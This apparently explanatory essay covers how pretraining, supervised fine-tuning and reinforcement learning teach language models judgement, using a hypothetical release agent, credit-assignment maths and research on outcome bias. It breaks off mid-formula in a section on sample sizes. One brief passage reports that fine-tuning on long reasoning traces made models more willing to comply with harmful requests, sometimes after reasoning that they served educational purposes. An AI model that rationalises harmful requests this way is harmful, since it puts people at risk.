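# Training signals for judgement in language models: ground truth, outcome rewards and credit assignment

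## What a judgement call is and how language models are trained

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output scores well on some measure, called the training signal. For many abilities, a good signal is easy to find, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or whether a program passes its tests. Judgement is harder to score because the event that would show whether a choice was good often hasn't happened yet when the model makes the choice.

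### Facts, formats and judgement calls

A judgement call is a choice made under uncertainty among defensible options, when no rule or fact available at the time settles it. It can still have a correct answer. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy expert Olivier Sibony about their 2021 book *Noise*, Sibony gives the obvious example of a doctor's diagnosis. If two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, but each diagnosis is still a judgement because neither doctor can look the answer up.

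Competent people differ on judgement calls by more than they expect. Sibony describes an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same accounts for one company and asked them to value it, using methods they were all supposed to share. Any two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average, and the firm's leaders had not known the spread was so wide. Kahneman and Sibony count this spread as error. Several answers can look defensible to professionals without being equally good. The disagreement does have limits, however. *Noise* places matters of judgement between fact and opinion, and distinguishes them by "the expectation of bounded disagreement" (quoted by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary). For example, two engineers can reasonably differ over whether to release a change on a Friday, but not over whether to delete the customer database.

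A judgement call can also be small. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026) describes how analysts at that investment firm sort news articles by whether they are worth an investor's time. The analysts dismiss an article about Greenland but read one about tariffs on China, although both touch on geopolitics and finance. They find the sorting trivial but struggle to explain how they do it. This is an edge case for the definition, because the analysts seem to feel almost no uncertainty, but it shows why a developer cannot simply write the judgement down as a rule for a model to follow.

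Developers also write rules for models, and both rules and judgement have drawbacks. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, notes that clear rules let people predict what a rule-follower will do and spot violations. Judgement adapts to situations that the rule-writer did not foresee, but "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Anthropic generally prefers judgement, and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. For training, the main difficulty is the loss of evaluability, because judgement is most useful in cases for which nobody has written a check in advance.

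### The release agent

Suppose a software company uses an agent to decide whether changes to its payment system go live. An agent is a language model that can call tools and act over several turns. One change fixes a bug that charges some customers twice. It also includes a database migration, which changes the structure of a database that already holds live data.

The agent reads the code and runs the tests, which pass. It tries the migration on a test copy of the database with a tenth of the rows, and the migration finishes in forty seconds. It searches past incidents and finds that a similar migration two years earlier locked a table and stopped all payments for an hour. Then it writes a report and either releases the change or holds it for more work. If the release causes an outage, the company will know within a week.

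The agent needs three different abilities. It has to recall what a database migration is and that a migration can lock a table, which anyone can check against a manual. It has to write its report in the form the company requires, with a summary, a list of the tests and a last line that reads "release" or "hold", which a ten-line script can check. It also has to decide between release and hold. Forty seconds on a tenth of the data might mean seven minutes on all of it, or something much worse, but every day of delay means more customers charged twice. Good engineers could argue for either choice, and on the day nobody has anything to check the decision against.

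### Three stages of training

Developers usually train such a model in stages, each with its own input and score. Every stage changes the model's weights, and therefore the probabilities it gives to tokens.

Pretraining comes first. The input is an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At every position in a passage the model gives probabilities to the possible next tokens, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Write xₜ for the token at position t and θ for the weights. The loss on one passage, which training tries to make small, is then

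L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. An optimiser then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, credit this stage with a model's general language patterns, world knowledge and reasoning capabilities. The release agent gets its knowledge of migrations at this stage.

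A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives the same name in the format of an answer, adding only the dates of Bush's two terms.

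Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the format of a response, using prompts that are each paired with an example written by a person or another model. For the release agent, these could be a few thousand past changes, each with an experienced engineer's report on it. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that, as Lambert describes, trainers mask the prompt so that only the response tokens count and the model does not learn to predict what users ask. The updates are also smaller. The open model OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning, a thirtieth as much. The loss depends on the probability the model assigns to each token of the engineer's report, not on whether the release went well.

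Reinforcement learning needs a set of prompts and a way to score responses, but no example responses. The model writes its own attempts, the scorer gives each one a score, and the optimiser makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards one particular response, whereas reinforcement learning compares whole responses and can also push the model away from bad ones. The score can come from many sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train ChatGPT, it comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict which of two responses people will prefer. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, which developers call a verifiable reward.

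The amount of data used at each stage varies a good deal. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning in 2022. Tülu 3, in 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Stages can also be repeated. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on more than 100,000 samples of reasoning, ran reinforcement learning until the gains stopped, fine-tuned again on some 800,000 samples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. In several recipes from 2026, developers train separate specialist models for different domains and then merge them into one final model; Kimi K3 used nine specialists.

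People disagree about how much the later stages of training add. *LIMA* hypothesised that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that the later stages mostly teach it which format to use. Lambert thinks this is wrong. A few thousand examples can change a model's manner, but reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also raises a pretrained model's scores across a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for R1, about 5% of what it used to pretrain the underlying model. Developers have since dramatically increased the computing power they put into the later stages, which fits Lambert's view. It is therefore only a first approximation to say that models get facts from pretraining, formats from fine-tuning and choices from reinforcement learning.

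### The agent's decision in the terms of reinforcement learning

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning is older than language models, and Lambert introduces it with a thermostat. The thermostat observes a state (the room is at 65°F), takes an action (heater on or off) and receives a reward, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that links states to actions, such as "on whenever the room is below 70°F". The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many trials, moves towards a policy that brings more reward.

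The release agent's policy is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The situation consists of the description of the change, the model's own earlier turns and the output of its tools. An action is what the model writes in one turn, such as a command to run the tests or the final decision. Zhang (2026) adds that an agent sees only part of its environment, in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how researchers divide credit for an outcome among the actions that led to it. For example, the release agent does not see the load on the payment database next Tuesday.

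A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with all the reasoning, actions, observations and the final answer. Its probability is a product:

P(τ) = p(s₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here τ is the trajectory, s₀ the starting situation, π the policy, and aₜ and sₜ the action and the situation at turn t. Training can change the factors marked π, which belong to the model, but not those marked p, which belong to the world and include how a table of forty million rows behaves during a migration.

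A rollout is one trajectory sampled from the model during training. Because the model samples its tokens at random according to their probabilities, ten rollouts on the same change will differ; eight might end in a release and two in a hold. In ordinary training on human preferences, a rollout is one prompt and one response, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. But an agent's actions change what it sees later, so an agent that never searches the incident record never reads about the locked table.

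A step is a unit of a trajectory that can receive credit, usually one turn or one stretch of reasoning. The unit can also be smaller, and Zhang divides a trajectory into turns, turns into segments and segments into tokens. A model solving a mathematics problem produces a single response of about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. Agents commonly take from ten to more than a hundred turns, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The release agent takes only five or six turns.

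The reward is the score, which an agent typically receives once, at the end, for everything it did. Suppose the company sets the reward at 1 for a release that causes no trouble, −4 for one that causes an outage, and 0 for holding the release.

An action's advantage is how much better it does than expected in the same situation: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected reward after taking action a in situation s, and V is the expected reward from that situation averaged over all the actions the policy might take. Suppose the agent has finished its investigation, its policy now releases 80% of the time, and the true risk of an outage is 10%. Releasing is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average, holding is worth 0, and the situation is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The advantage of releasing is +0.1 and that of holding is −0.4, so training should make releases more likely in similar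 situations. If the true risk is 30% instead, releasing is worth −0.5 and the situation is worth −0.4, so the signs reverse and the advantage is −0.1 for releasing and +0.4 for holding.

The agent's report could be identical in those two cases. The right direction for the update depends on a risk that nobody can determine from the report. Nobody can determine it from a single release either, because each release earns either 1 or −4 rather than the average.

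The developer therefore has several possible scores for one decision. Two are next-token losses, one on the manuals and forum posts used in pretraining and one on the engineer's example reports. The other three are rewards, one for a report in the correct form, one from a person or model that reads the report that day, and one based on the outage record a week later. If the same report, ending in "release", were followed by a quiet week in one case and an hour without payments in another, only the last score would differ. Any information the other scores carry about whether the decision was good has to come from what somebody already knew when they wrote the text or gave the rating.

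## What training on text and demonstrations leaves out

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train a model to imitate text that somebody else wrote. An experienced engineer's report ends in a judgement, and a model that learns to predict such reports must learn something about when engineers release a change and when they hold it. The common claim that imitation passes on knowledge and format but not judgement therefore can't be literally true. Still, there are reasons to expect a model to learn the judgement less well than the prose around it.

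The early evidence was mostly about style. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues hypothesized that later training mainly teaches format. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples, and human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The same year, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. The models picked up ChatGPT's style, and crowdworkers rated them as competitive with it. On automatic tests, however, they closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. Neither paper tested judgement calls, but a well-written release report could mislead a reader in the same way if it reached the wrong decision.

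### A few decision tokens among hundreds

The next-token loss is a sum over tokens, and hardly any of the tokens in a report express the decision. Suppose a report has 600 tokens before its last word, which is either "release" or "hold". If the model gives each of those 600 tokens a probability of 0.8, together they add 134 to the loss. If it gives the correct last word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69. Raising that probability to 1 would therefore cut the loss by half a percent. Raising the probability of every other token from 0.80 to 0.81 would cut it by more than ten times as much.

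This slows learning but doesn't prevent it. The update from the decision token is as strong as the update from any other token that the model predicts equally badly, so with enough examples the model will learn to predict decisions too. It may not learn to do so in a short training run on a few thousand examples, where nearly all of the training signal concerns wording.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, build a theory on this imbalance. They consider a model that can make several attempts at a problem, and they divide its policy in two. The sampling policy writes some reasoning and a candidate answer. The decision policy then either stops or tries again. One network does both jobs, but the probability of a trajectory with T attempts A₁ to A_T splits into separate factors:

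P(τ) = [π_sample(A₁) × … × π_sample(A_T)] × [π_d(retry | A₁) × … × π_d(retry | A_T₋₁)] × π_d(stop | A_T)

An attempt of several hundred tokens contributes several hundred terms to the logarithm of this product, while a decision contributes about one. Developers often add a KL penalty to the reward to keep a model's probabilities close to those of an earlier version. Zhao and colleagues prove that, because of this imbalance in terms, the penalty weighs far more heavily on sampling than on decisions. An outcome reward, by contrast, multiplies both kinds of term by the same number, the advantage of the whole trajectory. Zhao and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning resembles the KL penalty and so teaches decisions badly, but this is an analogy that their proof doesn't cover.

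Outcome rewards, like fine-tuning on demonstrations, train hundreds of prose tokens for every decision token, so this ratio can't fully explain how the two methods differ. They differ in the direction they push those tokens. If a report's wording has no effect on the result, good and bad outcomes push the wording in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel over many trajectories. Fine-tuning makes every token of every example more probable, so its pushes add up instead.

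Zhao and colleagues most prominently cite a result about correcting mistakes, from *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). That study collected about 6,000 mathematics problems for which the model Qwen3-8B had written both a solution that recovered from a wrong answer and one whose candidate answers were all correct. Kang, Deng and colleagues built five training sets that used the recovering solution for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the problems, and fine-tuned two other models on each set. They measured how often a right candidate answer came straight after a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues give the range as 3 to 5%, but the exact figures run from 3.6% to 5.9%. More recoveries in the data made little difference. Between the set with none and the set with all, the rate went from 5.0% to 5.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.1% to 3.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. This may be because the mistakes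 in the data were Qwen3-8B's, while the fine-tuned models had to catch their own.

The demonstrations did help by improving first answers. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues compared demonstrations cut off at the first candidate answer with ones that continued to a sixth, keeping the total number of tokens equal. The longer demonstrations raised accuracy by 4.05 points, 3.75 of which came from better first answers.

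Reinforcement learning was hardly any better at teaching correction, which does not fit the theory well. Kang and colleagues tested two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, but the gain from later corrections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. They tested the models on products of a three-digit number and another of three to nine digits. Up to five digits, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples with retries scored about the same, at over 90%. At six digits, reinforcement learning scored 90% and fine-tuning 49%. The scores were 72% and 4% at seven digits, and 34% and 0% at nine. Even on the hardest problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning still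 rejected 40 to 60% of its wrong answers. The fine-tuned model's rejection rate fell towards zero, so it mostly repeated its first attempt.

They connect these rates to accuracy with a formula. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, c the chance of stopping after a right answer and w the chance of retrying after a wrong one, then

accuracy = p × c / (1 − p(1 − c) − (1 − p)w)

With p = 0.2 and c = 1, a model that never rejects a wrong answer scores 20%, and one that rejects half of them scores 33%. Good decisions therefore help, but most of the gap at seven digits must come from the attempts themselves. The fine-tuned model nearly always stopped when it was right, so its final score of 4% means that no more than about 4% of its first attempts were right. If it had also rejected half its wrong answers, its score under the formula would be about 8%, still far below 72%.

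Developers can also correct the imbalance without any reward by giving each token its own weight in the loss. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such methods. One, SFTKey, trains only on the answer tokens, not the reasoning. Another scales each token's update by the probability the model gives that token. Zhao and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning lowered one model's score on a mathematics competition from 6.68 to 2.48, while this method raised it to 8.56. A company could likewise give the word "release" a hundred times its usual weight. The agent would then learn the engineer's choice faster, but it still wouldn't learn whether that choice was good.

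### The options not taken

A demonstration records what somebody did. It seldom records the options they rejected, and it usually ends before the result is in. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, work out the consequences in a simplified setting. They treat a plan as a path through a network of points joined by one-way links, and assume that a model's next move depends only on its current point and its target. Fine-tuning then has an exact best solution. Let N(g, s, k) be the number of times that training paths with target g move from point s to point k. The best imitator moves to k with probability

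P(k | g, s) = N(g, s, k) / Σⱼ N(g, s, j)

It reproduces the frequencies in its examples. Where it has no examples, any probabilities fit the data equally well.

If engineers released 80 of 100 past changes that looked alike and held the other 20, the best imitator releases such a change 80% of the time. The company's rewards are 1 for a quiet release and −4 for an outage, so the 80 releases would have earned +70 in total if two caused outages and −70 if thirty did. The imitator behaves the same way in both cases because the formula doesn't include outages.

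The training data has the fewest examples of situations that competent people avoid. An experienced engineer rarely has to rescue a migration that should never have started, so the example reports contain few such rescues. Yu and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models trained on the shortest correct paths did not learn to backtrack, while models trained with verifiable rewards did.

Wang and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning can closely resemble imitation. If a correct path earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0 and there is no KL penalty, each round of a basic form of reinforcement learning has the same loss as fine-tuning on the correct paths that the model has just produced. This still differs from ordinary fine-tuning because the outcome determines which examples count, and because the examples come from the model's own exploration and so can include correct paths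 that the original data lacked.

A developer can therefore put some information about outcomes into fine-tuning by choosing the examples. One round of filtering may not be enough, though. If thirty of the eighty releases caused outages and the company deletes those reports, fifty releases and twenty holds remain. The imitator still releases 71% of the time, because deleting the failed releases doesn't add any examples of holding.

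### What the demonstrator knew

Sometimes the person giving a demonstration knows something that the text omits. Ortega and colleagues analysed this problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), which examines what goes wrong when sequence models, which predict the next item from the previous ones, are used to choose actions.

Suppose the engineer who wrote the example reports sat near the payments team and heard each week whether the database would be busy. In the 70% of weeks when it would be quiet, she released. In busy weeks, when a release would have caused an outage, she held. Her reports never mention what she heard. A model trained on them sees identical evidence followed by "release" 70% of the time and "hold" 30% of the time, and learns those probabilities. With h for the hidden fact and π_E for the engineer's policy, it learns

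P(a | s) = Σₕ P(h | s) × π_E(a | s, h)

The engineer never caused an outage and earned 0.7 per change on average. Her copy also releases 70% of the time, but equally often in quiet and busy weeks. Each of its releases is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average, so it earns 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35 per change. An agent that allowed for not knowing whether a week is busy would do better by always holding, which earns 0.

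A sequence model uses everything in its context as evidence, including its own earlier output, and Ortega and colleagues are mainly concerned with the errors that follow. In the engineer's reports, the word "release" reliably indicated a quiet week. So once the model has written "release" itself, it predicts a quiet week, and it may go on to tell the on-call team that the change needs no extra monitoring. The paper calls such inferences delusions. In its notation, the model computes P(quiet | release), which is 1, when it should use P(quiet | do(release)), which is still 0.7. The "do" marks an action that the model chose itself, so the action gives no evidence about the database. More reports from the same engineer would only strengthen the false inference. Ortega and colleagues propose training the model to treat its actions as interventions, which requires corrections to its own choices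 as well as recordings of an expert's.

A simpler remedy is to have the engineer write down her reasons. This works when she knows what they are and the agent can find the same information, for example by querying a load forecast. It works less well for people like the Bridgewater analysts, who can't easily put their reasons into words. An outcome reward gives the agent an incentive to look for the missing fact, or to hold when it can't find it, though it doesn't supply the fact either.

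### Does supervised fine-tuning generalize?

If a model learns to imitate choices without learning the reasons for them, it should fail when circumstances change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu and colleagues, is the best-known test of this. It compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). In one of its tasks, a card game, the model combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. According to a summary by Zhao and colleagues, SFT lowered performance on unfamiliar versions of the tasks by 8 to 80%, while RL raised it by 3 to 61%. RL began from a model that had already had some SFT, so the experiment compared further imitation with imitation followed by rewards.

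Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their fine-tuned models failed in the same way. A Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the usual commands and none when the prompt renamed them. When the researchers kept the renamed prompt but scored the answers by the old names, success was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the instructions because they had never varied in training. When Lin and colleagues replaced the command names in each training example with random words, success with unfamiliar names rose to between 84% and 92%.

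Examples with written reasoning helped with harder puzzles too. Trained on examples with both varied prompts and reasoning, the Qwen model solved 40% of puzzles on a larger grid with two boxes, compared with 10% for reinforcement learning. The reasoning came from a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, and the researchers discarded its wrong answers. The examples without reasoning came from search programs that had found valid solutions. The demonstrations were therefore guaranteed to be correct, unlike an engineer's decision about a release.

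The length of training also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on 20,480 long mathematics solutions and tracked their scores in other subjects. Many scores fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that fine-tuning doesn't generalize. After eight passes through the data, Qwen3-14B had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test. Training on lower-quality solutions lowered the coding score to 20.4%.

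Training on long solutions to a toy arithmetic game also raised the science score, to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that models carry over procedures, such as checking a result or going back after a dead end, although weaker models tended to copy only the length. But the same training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request served educational purposes.

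Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, question whether earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning were fair, because reinforcement learning uses many attempts at each problem and fine-tuning usually uses one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores on twelve tests outside mathematics. The average rose from 33.8 to 43.8 after reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem. They then fine-tuned the original model on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B, from the model trained with reinforcement learning, or from a mixture of the two. In one set of runs, each problem came with a single correct solution. In another, the number of solutions matched the number of attempts in reinforcement learning, with 39,623 correct and 98,641 incorrect.

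| Source of the fine-tuning data | One correct solution per problem | Matched number of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from that model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With matched data, fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is too small to show that it was better, since each average has a standard error of about 0.4 and Hou and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. On a second model, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5.

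The source of the data made a large difference. At the full number of rollouts, examples from the model trained on outcomes gave a score of 43.7, compared with 36.7 for examples from Qwen3-14B. Once outcome training had produced an ability, imitation could pass nearly all of it on, but this doesn't show that demonstrators who never learned from outcomes could have supplied the same ability. The difference may instead arise because, as Hou and colleagues suggest, a model learns best from text close to what it would write itself. A comparison with rollouts from Qwen2.5-7B before any outcome training would help separate the two explanations.

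The incorrect rollouts are harder to reconcile with the claim that imitation needs outcomes. They made up 71% of the matched data, the loss covered all their tokens and nothing marked them as wrong, yet adding them improved the results. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of them with correct ones, the average changed only from 43.7 to 43.4. This is probably because most of the reasoning in a failed attempt is sound. Hou and colleagues had two larger models grade samples of the incorrect rollouts, and the models rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. More rollouts also covered more of the rarer solution methods, which the fine-tuned models then used on other tests.

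For judgement calls this helps only up to a point. In mathematics, sound steps usually lead to the right answer. The release agent can take sound steps throughout its investigation and still approve a bad release, which makes its work a good example of how to investigate but a bad example of how to decide.

Some of the gap that Hou and colleagues set out to close may come from how the model formatted its answers rather than from a failure to reason or generalize. After fine-tuning on single solutions from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give roughly 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model wasn't giving its answers in a form the grader could read. This test and a close variant of it account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points between that model and the one trained by reinforcement learning.

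Other recent results are mixed. Yu and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which performance on unfamiliar tasks first rose and then fell during fine-tuning, the reverse of what Ren and colleagues saw. They also cite work in which ten examples with corrupted content were enough to improve reasoning substantially, which looks like imitation of format. In other work they cite, fine-tuned models combined simple skills to solve new problems, which imitation of format doesn't seem to explain. The evidence no longer supports the slogan that fine-tuning memorizes, but nearly all of it comes from mathematics, puzzles and exam questions, where the correct answer exists before the model starts. None of these experiments tests whether imitation teaches a model to decide well when the result is still open.

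### Outcomes in ordinary text, and what remains of the claim

Pretraining text also describes the results of many decisions. Engineers publish accounts of outages, doctors write up cases, historians describe campaigns that failed, and forum users report that a suggested fix made things worse. When a text describes a decision and then its consequences, the next-token loss trains the model to predict the consequences from the decision. The release agent could have learned from published incident reports that migrations lock tables, and could weigh that risk sensibly before it saw an outage of its own.

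Text can misrepresent how often things happen because people write about some results more than others. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 migrations cause an outage, and that engineers write up every outage but only one in twenty of the 900 migrations that go smoothly. The text then contains 100 outages and 45 smooth migrations, and a model that estimated the risk from these counts would put it at 69%, when the true figure is 10%. In a field where people publicise their successes and don't report their failures, the model would underestimate the risk instead.

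Imitation can pass on a good deal of judgement, especially when the demonstrators were good, their reasons are in the text and the examples are varied. But outcomes can affect what an imitator learns only by affecting the text, through what people wrote or which examples a developer kept. Fine-tuning on experts' verdicts has the same limit, since the model still learns to match what the experts thought.

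A model trained on many engineers' reports can beat the average engineer, because picking the most common decision removes some of the variation between individuals. But it can't remove a mistake that the engineers share. If they all assume that a migration on ten times as many rows takes ten times as long, but on this database it takes fifty times as long, every report will contain the same faulty estimate, and the company will find the error only by looking at what happened after the releases.

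## When a later outcome shows that a judgement was right

A sound decision can end badly, so the outcome of a release is only weak evidence about the decision. The company's rewards are 1 for a quiet release, −4 for an outage and 0 for holding. Releasing a change with outage risk p has an average reward of (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p, so releasing is the better choice whenever the risk is below 20%.

Suppose the agent releases 100 changes that each carry a 10% risk of an outage, which is the right decision, and 100 that each carry a 30% risk, which is the wrong one. On average, 40 of the 200 releases cause outages, and 10 of those 40 are good decisions. Of the 160 releases that cause no outage, 70 are bad decisions. An outage therefore raises the chance that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%, while the absence of an outage lowers it only to 44%.

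### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is letting a result change one's view of a decision when the result gives no new information about the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, distinguish this error from legitimate uses of a result. An evaluator who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a disaster as a hint that there were warning signs. A result can also improve people's estimates of the odds for next time. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition learns something about the deck, but someone who draws from an ordinary deck and puts the card back does not. The error arises when the evaluator already has all the information the decision-maker had, including the odds, and still rates the decision lower because it turned out badly.

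In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70. The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. When the last eight students were asked whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

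Readers of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than the description says, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. When a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, people rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. Ratings also depended on the result of the option he rejected. When he took the sure $200, people rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

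In the last experiment, the bias worked against the better decision. Students imagined a partner who bets for both of them on drawing a red card, first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. The partner's switch to the ordinary deck makes more sense after a loss than after a win. Yet of the 29 students whose partner lost both times, 12 became less willing to let the partner choose again and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 whose partner won both times, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

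Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed, a larger gap than in the original study. But unlike the students in the 1988 study, most of them said that evaluators should take outcomes into account. Only 44 said evaluators should not, and the gap in their ratings was 0.75. Judging a decision by its outcome may therefore be a standard that many people accept rather than a mistake.

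Language models can make a similar error when they learn from their own work. Some agents write themselves a lesson after each run and read it before the next. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested eleven models on 256 invented office tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools to choose from. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, the better tool failed because of a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson about that run, and a fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result and the lesson before choosing a tool. It picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

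Some of that may be reasonable caution. When it was unclear from the log whether failures were connected, the better tool might still have been broken, and the effect was about 18 percentage points. It was about 4 points when the log listed the failures as independent. In an exploratory breakdown by model, six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, clearly showed the effect, while it was below 10 points for the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand cut the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that also allowed them to answer that nothing needed to change cut it to 3.1%.

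An outcome reward has the same fault in any single update. If the agent rightly releases a change with a 10% risk and an outage follows, training makes such releases less likely. But training averages over many releases, unlike a lesson written from one run. With the figures from the first section, where the situation was worth 0.4, each quiet release scores 0.6 above that value and each outage 4.4 below it. Over ten such releases, nine quiet ones contribute +5.4 and one outage −4.4. The net of +1.0 correctly makes such releases slightly more likely.

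### Truth at once, truth later and truth never

How long a developer must wait for ground truth depends on the task. A unit test, which runs a small piece of code and compares the result with the expected one, takes seconds, as does checking a sum against its known answer. Chance has almost no effect on these results, but a test covers only what its writer thought of. For example, the release agent's tests can all pass on a change that will lock a table of forty million rows.

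Other answers can be checked only once the outcome is known, as with predictions about an outage, an election or a court ruling. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues point out in *Future-as-Label* (2026) that the passage of time labels such cases automatically, whereas the usual verifiable rewards need an immediate check. For this reason, Levy places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability" in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025). Somebody must also define the event in advance. If the company counts only outages within seven days, a release that fails on the ninth day is recorded as having had no outage. A forecast of 10% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so forecasters need proper scoring rules, which are designed to score probabilities.

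For some judgements, no later outcome shows whether they were right. If the agent held back a change, nobody will find out whether releasing it that day would have caused an outage. No later event will show whether an article about tariffs was worth ten minutes of an investor's time, either. For these judgements, a developer has to rely on a judge or find a way to learn about them from other cases where the outcome is known.

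### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose the company has one of two versions of the agent and considers both equally likely. On the same kind of change, one version's releases succeed 80% of the time and the other's succeed 85% of the time. One successful release multiplies the odds in favour of the better version by 85/80, which raises its probability from 50% to 51.5%. One failure instead multiplies the odds by 15/20, which lowers the probability from 50% to 43%.

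To tell the two apart reliably, the company can run each on its own set of changes and compare the success rates. The usual convention sets two targets. If the versions were really equal, the test should report a difference no more than 5% of the time (the significance level), and if they really differ by the stated amount, it should detect this 80% of the time (the power). The number of cases each version needs is then approximately

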